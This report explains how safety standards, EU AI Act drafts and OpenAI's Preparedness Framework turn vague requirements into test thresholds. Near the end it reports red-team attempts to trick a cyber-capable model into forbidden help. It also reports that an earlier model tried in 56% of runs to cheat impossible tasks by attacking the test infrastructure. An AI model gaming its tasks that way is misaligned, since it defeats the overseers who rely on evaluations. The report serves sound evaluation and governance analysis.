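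The system missed only 0.6% of the images of the child within 80 metres, although Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome group. Nearly all the missed images of the child were from farther away, beyond the required range.

The results for the construction worker are more worrying, partly because a braking system needs to recognise people who work on roads. He accounts for 92% of the additional misses that the safety cage caused, probably because his clothes looked unlike anything in the training data. The paper lists him under "males", since he was the only man in the verification data, and doesn't discuss the increase in misses. SMIRK also keeps ignoring an object once the cage has rejected it, so a single wrong rejection can prevent braking altogether.

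The system missed 22% of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture. The 7% limit applies to the average over everyone within 50 metres, so this small group had almost no effect on the result. The team recorded the weakness in its log of expected errors.

One requirement changed between the specification and the test. The specification requires 99% of five-image runs to contain no more than one miss, so only 1% may contain two or more. The results tables allow 3%. Two or more misses occurred in 2.3% of the system's runs, so it passed the test but failed the written requirement. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and it reports that all requirements were met during verification.

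The team also tested the whole system in simulated drives. From 2,430 possible combinations of conditions, it chose 25 drives with a pedestrian so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and had barely slowed when they collided. That drive still passed because the pass condition was that SMIRK should start braking.

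Borg and colleagues conclude that they have shown how to provide sufficient evidence for SMIRK's machine learning within its narrow operating conditions. They warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they have not systematically analysed how the safety case would carry over to one. The simulator contains only what the team put into it, so it exposed the model to very few objects other than pedestrians. SMIRK is not designed to detect people sitting or lying on the road, and every simulated pedestrian looked the same to the radar. The industrial partners were also so wary of any suggestion of liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what.

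Assurance 2.0, an approach to safety cases proposed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, puts more emphasis on finding such weaknesses. Developers look for "defeaters", which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, and record how they dealt with each one. For SMIRK, the change from 1% to 3% would be an obvious defeater for the claim that the detector met its requirements.

### Deriving a pass mark from a risk target

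SMIRK has no calculation that connects its 93% to an acceptable level of harm. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, sets out such a calculation, using the example of a camera system that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and alerts the crew if it finds one.

Aviation guidance links the permitted probability of a failure to its severity. A missing alert counts as minor because the pilots are also looking for signs, and the limit for minor failures is one per 1,000 flight hours. An earlier study of the same system divided up the permitted risk using a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, and allotted 4 failures per 10,000 flights to missed signs. The limit for each taxi operation is half that, 2 in 10,000, mainly because an average flight passes two signs.

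The system examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign. Taxiing speed, braking, the pilot's reaction time and the camera's required range determine that number. The system confirms a sign if the neural network detects it in at least six images, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, the probability of failure is

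P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Setting the result equal to 0.0002 gives p ≈ 0.124. Pai chooses a stricter limit of 0.1, so the network must detect the sign in at least 90% of test images that contain one. At exactly 90%, the formula gives a failure probability of about 0.00005, a quarter of the limit.

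Pai also calculates how many test images this requires. For a tolerance ε and a permitted probability δ that the measured error rate is off by more than ε, the minimum number of independent images is

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With a tolerance of 1.2 percentage points and δ of one in 1,000, n is 26,393.

This improves on borrowing a number, because a reader can trace the 90% back to the severity of a missed alert. Some steps are still choices, such as how many detections the system needs to confirm a sign. If it needed only five, the network could miss about 17% of images. If it needed seven, the network could miss only about 8%. The earlier study chose five and used a different probability formula, which gave a limit of 19% for the same risk target. Requiring fewer detections also makes false alarms more likely. Pai leaves false detections for later work and acknowledges that the current requirements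 are too optimistic because they don't account for them.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem because it fails for consecutive images. Pai acknowledges this, but argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting requirements as long as nobody relies on it when verifying them. However, as in the invented pedestrian example, a network that missed the same tenth of signs every time would meet the 90% requirement and still fail on 10% of signs, which is 500 times the permitted rate. The per-image pass mark therefore can't replace a test of the original limit, which Pai keeps as a separate requirement. Showing directly, at 95% confidence, that the network meets that limit would take about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a failure, by the zero-event formula used for test miles.

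With the safety cage, SMIRK missed about 2% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If the misses had been independent, about 0.4% of five-image runs would have contained two or more misses. The actual share was 2.3%, about six times as high.

### Deciding what kind of evidence a clause requires

Some requirements call for an explanation instead of a score. For example, an engineer investigating why a car swerved needs to know the cause. Several standards require this kind of evidence without specifying which tools can provide it. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) translates these requirements into testable criteria and records the interpretations it relied on. All four authors work for the chipmaker NVIDIA.

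They searched AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by faults in vehicle electronics, for clauses that explicitly or implicitly require explanations. They graded each requirement as hard, soft or a gap, but the paper gives no totals for each grade. They derived 19 criteria from the clauses.

| Stage of development or use | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 |
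| Safety requirements | 2 |
| Data management | 3 |
| Model development | 1 |
| Model verification | 2 |
| Monitoring in use | 3 |
| Incident investigation | 4 |

Clauses in ISO/PAS 8800 describe how a triggering condition leads to an AI error that then spreads through the system, and they require developers to identify such errors. Priyadershi and colleagues drew on these clauses for one of their criteria, which requires a method's output to contain a directed causal path from the input condition to the hazardous behaviour. SHAP, a popular tool that ranks a model's inputs by how much they contributed to its output, fails because a ranking doesn't show what caused what. A structural causal model, which maps how variables affect one another, meets the criterion.

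The paper states two interpretive choices. First, it takes "causal" evidence to require interventions, so the method must estimate what would happen if someone changed one factor, such as image brightness. In ordinary engineering use, the word could mean just a well-reasoned account. Second, it takes a duty to identify shortcomings in data to include identifying which triggering conditions are under-represented. The paper acknowledges that other readings would favour particular methods less.

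They then scored six types of explanation method, giving two points for each criterion a method satisfied and one for each it partly satisfied. Structural causal models satisfied 16 of the 19 criteria and partly satisfied the rest. SHAP satisfied four, partly satisfied six and failed nine. Causal methods counted as necessary at a stage if the best of them beat the best alternative by at least 30% of the available points. In hazard identification, the best causal method scored 8 out of 8 and the best alternative scored 3, a gap of 62.5%. The gap was 50% in both data management and incident investigation, and causal methods had no lead at any other stage.

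These scores depend only on the form of the output, so a causal model with the wrong arrows would get the same marks as a correct one. In the paper's test on 1,996 driving clips with seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog and darkness, the causal model connected only three kinds to changes in the car's planned path at the main statistical setting. A simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips found an effect for all seven. A developer could therefore choose the type of method that the criteria favour and learn less from it than from a cruder one.

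The verdicts also depend on the authors' own scoring. They checked that all three stages would stay above the 30% threshold if any single score changed by one step, but this check doesn't test their reading of "causal", which affects several criteria at once. They plan to have two or three outside raters score the methods and review the criteria that go furthest beyond the wording of the standards, and have committed to downgrading any verdict the raters contest.

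## What do the ISO/IEC and European AI standards specify, and what do they leave open?

ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2023, applies to a whole organisation that builds or uses AI, whereas ISO 21448 and AMLAS apply to a particular car or component. It is a management-system standard, so it sets requirements for how the organisation runs its AI work but not for how well a model must perform.

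### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its leaders adopt an AI policy and set objectives. The organisation then writes its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, assesses its risks against them, and assesses how its AI systems could affect people and society.

Next, the organisation selects controls to deal with the risks. An annex lists 38, on subjects such as data, suppliers and human oversight. The organisation can leave out a control or add its own, but it must justify each inclusion and exclusion in a document called a statement of applicability. It must then operate the controls, audit itself and correct whatever went wrong.

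The controls are also process requirements. One requires the organisation to define and document its own approach to verifying and validating its AI systems, and another requires it to define its own data-quality requirements and make sure its data meet them.

Suppose two companies sell chatbots that answer questions about medicines. The first sets a limit of 2% for answers with a serious error, measures 3% and releases its chatbot anyway. The second sets a limit of 10%, measures 8% and releases its own. An auditor should record a failure at the first company because it ignored its own limit. The second could be certified, even though its chatbot makes serious errors nearly three times as often. The auditor could question the second company's reasons for choosing 10%, but the standard has no figure to compare that limit with.

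A certificate therefore means that an outside auditor found that, within the stated scope, the company's management system meets the standard and staff follow it. It isn't evidence that anyone outside the company tested a given model. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year, so a company can release several models between audits.

ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for certifiers. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, mainly on how much auditors must know about AI and how much time they must spend. That should stop certifiers from sending auditors who know nothing about AI. However, auditors still assess the management system, and they have no pass mark to apply, however well qualified they are.

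### Technical standards that define measures

Other ISO/IEC documents cover the model and its data directly. They standardise how to measure a property but leave the user to set the required level.

| Document | What it defines | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) | How to calculate and report the performance of systems that sort things into classes | Which measures matter and what score passes |
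| ISO/IEC 5259-2 (2024) | Measures of data quality, such as completeness | The target for each measure |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | How to use mathematical proof to check that a neural network's output stays stable when its input changes | Which changes to consider, and how large |

None of the three sets a general pass mark. Shared formulas are still useful, because two companies that report the same measure can be sure they calculated it the same way. But the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them are suitable.

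| | Tool A | Tool B | Rejecting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable people shortlisted | 80 | 55 | 0 |
| Unsuitable people shortlisted | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Accuracy: correct decisions among all decisions | 94% | 95% | 90% |
| Precision: suitable people among those shortlisted | 67% | 92% | None shortlisted |
| Recall: suitable people who reach the shortlist | 80% | 55% | 0% |

Tool B is more accurate, but it rejects 45 suitable people, while tool A rejects 20. An employer who has to interview everyone on the shortlist might still prefer B, but a suitable applicant would have a better chance with A. A program that rejects everyone is 90% accurate, so a 90% accuracy requirement would be worthless.

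### The legal route from the AI Act to a presumption of conformity

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems in open wording. Under Article 15, they must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of these systems, such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates people's credit, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. In the instructions for use, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its name) must state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them.

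Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk management system. The risk that remains after safety measures must be "judged to be acceptable", and the provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the system's intended purpose. The Act leaves the provider to choose those thresholds.

The SMIRK team reported its results for repeated misses against a looser limit than the one it had specified. A provider that did this with a high-risk system would have trouble showing that its threshold was "prior defined", and an inspector could find the fault by comparing two documents. Showing that a threshold was too lenient from the start would take a separate argument about what is appropriate.

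Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. They acquire legal force in four steps.

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission made its first request on AI in 2023, while the Act was still a proposal. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts from an EU-funded standards project, lists accuracy and robustness as separate items in it.
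2. A joint committee of the two bodies, called JTC 21, writes a draft, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it.
3. The Commission assesses the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
4. A provider that follows the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

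Following the standard is voluntary. If a provider follows it, the system is presumed to comply with the Act, and an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. A provider that uses its own method has to explain why that method satisfies the Act.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring this benefit. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act. JTC 21 wrote a separate quality-management standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *prEN 18286*, defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, whereas organisations using ISO/IEC 42001 choose their own objectives.

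### Tracing "appropriate level of accuracy"

A provider of exam-scoring software could start with that draft to find out what Article 15 means by an appropriate level of accuracy. It requires the provider to turn the law into requirements for the system, including accuracy "according to the intended purpose". The requirements must be complete, unambiguous and verifiable. Test plans must contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, and other people must be able to reproduce the tests.

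This means the provider can't just promise good accuracy in its plan, but it doesn't give the provider a number or a way to derive one. Before release, the provider must review whether its requirements are documented, cover what the law requires and can be met. SMIRK's borrowed accuracy requirement of 93% was documented, testable and achievable, but under the draft, SMIRK's developers would still have to argue that 93% was appropriate.

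For more on accuracy testing, the draft refers the provider to another draft, prEN 18229-2 ("EN" marks a European standard and "pr" a draft). This reference is now out of date. JTC 21 had planned one framework for logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, but later divided it into parts. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 2 as a standard on transparency. DIN, the German standards body, also has a page called *AI trustworthiness framework*, which still gives Part 2 the title "Accuracy and robustness" but describes it as covering transparency.

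Part 4 now covers accuracy, and DIN lists the project as having begun on 4 August 2026. StandICT.eu gives its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy, for no particular sector. With that scope, Part 4 may well cover how providers should choose and justify an accuracy level, but it is unlikely to set a minimum level for exam scoring.

Providers of systems that analyse images have more guidance. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18281* (2026), a draft on evaluating computer vision, defines about 40 measures and specifies which suit each task. For object detectors, for example, it defines intersection over union, the overlap measure that the SMIRK team used, and covers how to match the system's boxes with the true ones before calculating a score.

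According to its scope, these measures are snapshots of performance under defined test conditions and can't by themselves guarantee stable performance under other conditions. How to select and weight them depends partly on where people will use the system and the possible consequences of an error. The scope covers definitions, guidance and rules for carrying out the measurements, but does not mention required scores.

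A provider might instead work backwards from acceptable risk, as Pai did for the aircraft sign detector. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It contains a process for setting criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk, with an annex on fundamental rights. Pai could start from a limit in existing aviation guidance, but a provider of exam-scoring software also has to write the equivalent limit itself.

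The draft constrains the choice a little by requiring providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which it defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. If most exam-scoring tools on the market gave the wrong grade to one pupil in 50, a provider that accepted one wrong grade in ten would have to justify it. For a new kind of product, there may be no accepted practice to compare with.

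The provider of the exam software still has to make most of the decisions. It must decide whether a single examiner or a panel sets the correct grade, and whether a score one grade too high counts as an error. It must also choose which subjects and pupils to include in the test, and whether the software has to pass separately for pupils writing in a second language. Suppose two human examiners agree on 70% of essays and the software agrees with an examiner on 75%. The provider could present this as better than a human second marker, while a parent could object that the software disagrees with the examiner on one essay in four. The drafts don't specify which comparison determines whether the level of accuracy is appropriate.

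### Where the European standards stood in December 2026

The quality-management standard, EN 18286, was finished first. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

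EN 18286 mainly helps providers show compliance with Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system. Its legal effect is narrower than the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything". No other AI Act standard seems to have been cited by early December, so a provider's quality system could be presumed to comply with the Act, but there would be no presumption that the product is accurate enough or its remaining risk acceptable.

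| Subject | Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published and cited |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft of May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft of 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project listed as begun in August 2026 |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Draft of March 2026 |
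| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |

Much of this work is late. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1* shows that the logging draft went out for comment 15 months after its due date of February 2025. The cybersecurity draft was about eight months late, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a new calendar that sets strict time limits for resolving comments but is subject to regular updates.

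*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems and cited the late standards as one reason. For uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and exam scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

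The standards may or may not be ready by then. EN 18286 took about a year to go from its October 2025 draft to citation. At the same pace, the Commission could cite the risk-management standard in spring 2027, although DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that German comments on the draft closed only on 11 November. An accuracy standard would need to go out for comment almost immediately to be cited by December 2027.

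Under Article 41, the Commission can write and adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss a deadline or deliver inadequate standards. Following these rules also creates a presumption of conformity. The Omnibus lists common specifications among the measures that were late, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted any under the Act by early December 2026.

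Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. The Omnibus allows self-assessment of products with high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements, including accuracy and risk management. With only the quality-management standard cited, no manufacturer could yet meet that condition.

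### Whether a general standard could set numbers

Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) predicted much of this in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They warned that precise AI standards would be hard to write and that vague ones would make compliance expensive and enforcement inconsistent. They also reported that people setting standards at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to choose thresholds for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority. Consumer and civil-rights groups agreed that such decisions belonged in the democratic process.

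Their forecast has held up well on the main point. The 2026 risk-management draft leaves acceptable risk levels to providers, and the delays were serious enough to move the legal deadlines. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so it is still unknown whether enforcement will be inconsistent. One improvement is that the drafts now separate technologies, as Pouget and Zuhdi called for. Computer vision has its own draft, with measures matched to individual tasks.

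They also proposed that the Commission consider setting some thresholds itself. For example, a consistent 20% disparity between protected groups in a job-evaluation system's scores would trigger further investigation. The Commission doesn't seem to have adopted such a threshold. Even this one would need more detail, because a tool could give two groups similar average scores and still reject far more suitable people from one of them.

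The argument against putting numbers in a general standard is strong, because Article 15 applies to both surgical robots and CV sorters, and no single score could be sensible for both. In the hiring example, a system could reach 90% accuracy by rejecting everyone without reading their applications. If suitable and unsuitable people had been equally common, rejecting everyone would have scored 50%, and 90% might have been demanding. Pouget and Zuhdi add that developers build AI in many ways and that tests give limited information about how a system will behave in new situations.

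But without numerical thresholds in the standards, the presumption of conformity can rest on paperwork. A provider could choose a lenient threshold, record its reasons, test carefully and pass, and an authority that later opened the file would find every required document. For most Annex III uses, the Act also lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, so no outsider has to read the file before the product goes on sale.

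The paperwork has some value because it fixes the threshold before the test, gives an authority a record to challenge, and lets buyers compare published accuracy figures when two providers use the same measure. But it doesn't help much against a weak threshold that the provider has honestly documented, unless the authority has its own view of what the threshold should have been.

Standards can set numbers for particular uses even when it is difficult to choose one number for every use. Pouget and Zuhdi describe an EU common specification for medical tests that detect infections such as HIV and SARS-CoV-2. It states how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, what to measure and what results are good enough. The specification covers a narrow purpose, and laboratories can usually establish whether a sample came from an infected person.

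Some AI systems resemble those tests more than others. A face-matching system has a right answer, because two photographs either show the same person or don't. iTeh Standards' *Personal identification* describes a standard for evaluating biometric products that defines "pass", "fail" and acceptance thresholds. A hiring tool has no comparable right answer, because employers disagree about who is suitable and never see how the people they rejected would have done. Numerical limits therefore look most feasible in standards for single, well-defined tasks. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and existing product laws together. Those standards could include such limits, but their stated purpose is to reduce duplicated testing and documentation.

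## How do frontier AI developers turn the EU code and their own frameworks into tests?

Harmonised standards are meant for high-risk systems such as exam-scoring software, while the EU uses the Code for the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* take on ten commitments. The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the matching duties under the AI Act. The chapter sets out a fairly detailed procedure but leaves each company to write its own risk limits, so the commitments are mostly turned into tests in company documents. OpenAI's documents are a good example because in 2026 the company placed a model in its highest category of cyber capability for the first time and published much of its evidence.

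### The Code's sequence

A company that has signed the Code must go through the full process at least once before it puts a model on the market.

1. It identifies the risks. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.
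2. It analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number or just a word such as "moderate".
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has written into its own framework (Measure 4.1).
4. It decides whether to proceed, which Measure 4.2 permits only if the risks are acceptable.
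5. If they are not, it adds safeguards, restricts or withholds the model as necessary, and repeats the process from the start.
6. It sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision in detail and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The Code gives numbers for reporting, evaluation time and security, but none for what level of capability is dangerous or what probability of disaster is acceptable. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The Code gives twenty business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. A company's security must withstand attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

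### What Measure 4.1 fixes

For each of the four listed risks, the company must define "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of dangerous capability. It must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable and why that method works.

| Element | What the Code fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | They describe capabilities and are measurable | Which capabilities, how many tiers and where each begins |
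| Highest tier | The model has not reached it | How far it lies above the model |
| Safety margin | It suits the risk and allows for uncertainty | Its size and form |
| Acceptable risk | The company justifies its criteria | The criteria themselves |

The safety margin has to allow for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests fail to bring out its full ability, and that users find ways around the safeguards.

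Measure 4.1 does not explicitly require the company to define its tiers before it tests the model. The closest thing to a deadline is in Measure 1.1, which requires the company to approve its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. By then the company may already have most of its test results, so it could in principle set a tier just above the model's score. Article 9 of the AI Act is stricter about timing for high-risk systems, whose metrics and thresholds must be "prior defined". The Code's main protection against a tier set to suit the model's results is that the company must justify the tier to the AI Office.

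### The "state of the art" duty

The Code requires evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates to be at least state of the art. Its glossary defines state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, which is whatever providers of the models it covers accept as the best methods at the time. The draft European risk-management standard uses a similar phrase but requires less, so a test that most developers use could meet that standard and still fall short of the Code's.

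The advantage is that the duty changes with the field. Suppose every developer measures cyber ability with the same 40 software flaws, and one developer discovers that models have memorised the answers and builds a new set. A company that kept using only the old set would find it hard to call its testing state of the art, even though nobody had amended the Code. The disadvantage is that there is no list of qualifying methods. The company makes the first judgement about whether its methods qualify and has to keep a written justification in case the AI Office asks for it.

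The Code is a little more specific about elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Testers might give the model better tools, more computing time or further training. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the company's risk scenarios and test it with the tools it is likely to have in use. If a scenario involves a cyberattack by a criminal gang, asking the model a few questions in a chat window would fall well short of this minimum.

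### "Critical" cyber capability at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a frontier safety framework, a published policy that sets out which capabilities would be dangerous, how the company tests for them, and what safeguards they require. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two capability thresholds for each area, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

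In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for them "without human intervention". (An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a software flaw, a zero-day is a flaw the software's maintainers don't yet know about, and a hardened system has extra protection against attack.) The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets when given only a general goal.

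This is much more specific than "acceptable risk", but it isn't yet a test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, criticizes the framework for including almost nothing about the evaluations themselves, so readers have to look for them in system cards, the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models.

OpenAI first applied the threshold in August 2026 to Astra, a model it had not yet released. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. It cited expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days, but gave no scores. It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the threshold.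 It released Astra on 3 September, together with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

#### Benchmark scores

The most quotable evidence is a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in one component of a web browser. For each flaw, the model receives the faulty code, a short description and the later fix, and tries to build a working exploit.

The score is weak evidence for the exploit condition. All 41 flaws are public, so the benchmark cannot show that a model finds unknown ones. The model may also remember the public flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI acknowledged that the results may be inflated.

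The company therefore built a second set from 20 high-severity flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days it discovered during the test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that Astra scored 39.0% on the newer set. Memory may explain part of the drop from 100%, but the scoring probably matters too. ExploitBench combines the results of five attempts and gives credit for partial progress, whereas OpenAI describes results on the newer set as rates of complete success. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks with no credit for partial progress.

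#### Expert assessments

OpenAI's specialists also set Astra to work on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. They watched for safety problems and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control in less than 12 hours. OpenAI's 1 September announcement describes Astra combining several flaws in this attack, while its system card describes Astra using one.

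In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, an outside security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra discovered zero-days in widely used products, including a database system and a mobile device. It solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular observed no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Irregular had grouped the challenges by expected difficulty, which seems to have been hard to predict, since Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and only 30% of the "Medium" ones.

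#### Matching the evidence to the definition

The exploit condition contains at least seven requirements, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

| Words in the definition | Evidence for Astra | What needed judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "functional" | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Little, since experts could run them |
| "zero-day" | Previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI reported to the maintainers | Little |
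| "all severity levels" | Several serious flaws, but no breakdown by severity | Whether success with serious flaws implies success with the rest |
| "many" | Two systems in OpenAI's expert tests and more in Irregular's | How many is enough |
| "hardened" | The public release of the browser and a hardened operating system | Which protections have to be switched on |
| "real-world critical systems" | Widely used software in a laboratory | Whether a browser is a critical system |
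| "without human intervention" | No expert ideas, but a request to adapt the browser attack | Whether that request counts as intervention |

"Hardened" is the most difficult of these terms to settle from the published evidence. OpenAI applies the word to the systems that Astra broke into, while Irregular saw no success against targets it considered fully hardened. Both can be right, because they tested different products and neither published a list of the protections a hardened system must have.

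OpenAI's summary of the threshold is also looser than the definition, and it fits the evidence better. It describes Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems" without "a person guiding each step". The summary omits the words "all severity levels" and "critical", and a model could meet it even if a person guided some of the steps.

A hypothetical stricter version of the framework could require working exploits for unknown flaws in at least eight of ten named products, each in its default configuration, with no instructions after the first. Two evaluators would then usually reach the same answer. But the list would need constant revision, and a model that succeeded on only seven products would miss the threshold but might still be extremely dangerous.

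The designation brought OpenAI delays, extra monitoring and restrictions on the model's use, so the company had little reason to overstate the evidence for it. An equally loose reading would be more worrying if a developer used it to argue that a model was below a threshold.

The card's most relevant result for the whole-attack condition comes from Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten, with an average success rate of 59%. OpenAI doesn't specify which of the two conditions Astra met.

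#### From the designation to the release

Under OpenAI's framework, the company can release a model rated Critical only if it finds that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is another goal that someone must turn into tests.

The published evidence for Astra included a set of requests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help. Astra refused 91.5% of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Four private companies tried to find ways around the full set of safeguards and found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

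These results are better than the previous model's, but OpenAI did not publish the refusal rate it would have considered too low. A rate of 91.5% would be poor if the model were the only barrier, because a patient attacker could keep trying. OpenAI also uses classifiers that check conversations and can block answers, and it limits advanced cyber work to approved users. Whether 91.5% is sufficient depends on how often an attack that gets past the model also gets past these other safeguards.

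### Proxy evaluations and their pass marks

Some capabilities are too dangerous to test directly. For example, a company can't responsibly let a beginner try to make a biological weapon to find out whether its model helps. A proxy evaluation instead measures something safer that should correlate with the dangerous capability.

In biology, OpenAI's High threshold concerns "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create known threats. Assistance is counterfactual if it goes beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021. OpenAI assumes that lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it tests whether the model can spot and fix problems in experiments. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have the capability.

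| Test | Pass mark | Origin of the pass mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | Estimated 80th percentile of 36 experts | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | The experts' most common answers | 63.33% | 90.00% |
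| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.44% | 63.46% |

With refusals counted as successes, Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High. ("Passing" is bad news here, since a pass suggests a dangerous ability.)

These pass marks have a clearer origin than SMIRK's borrowed 93%, because a reader can see which experts took the test and how they did. But the link between the pass marks and the threshold is still an assumption. A model that beats four out of five experts on a written test could be bad at explaining things to beginners, so it might not help a novice in a laboratory. OpenAI accepts that studies in real laboratories might change its conclusion.

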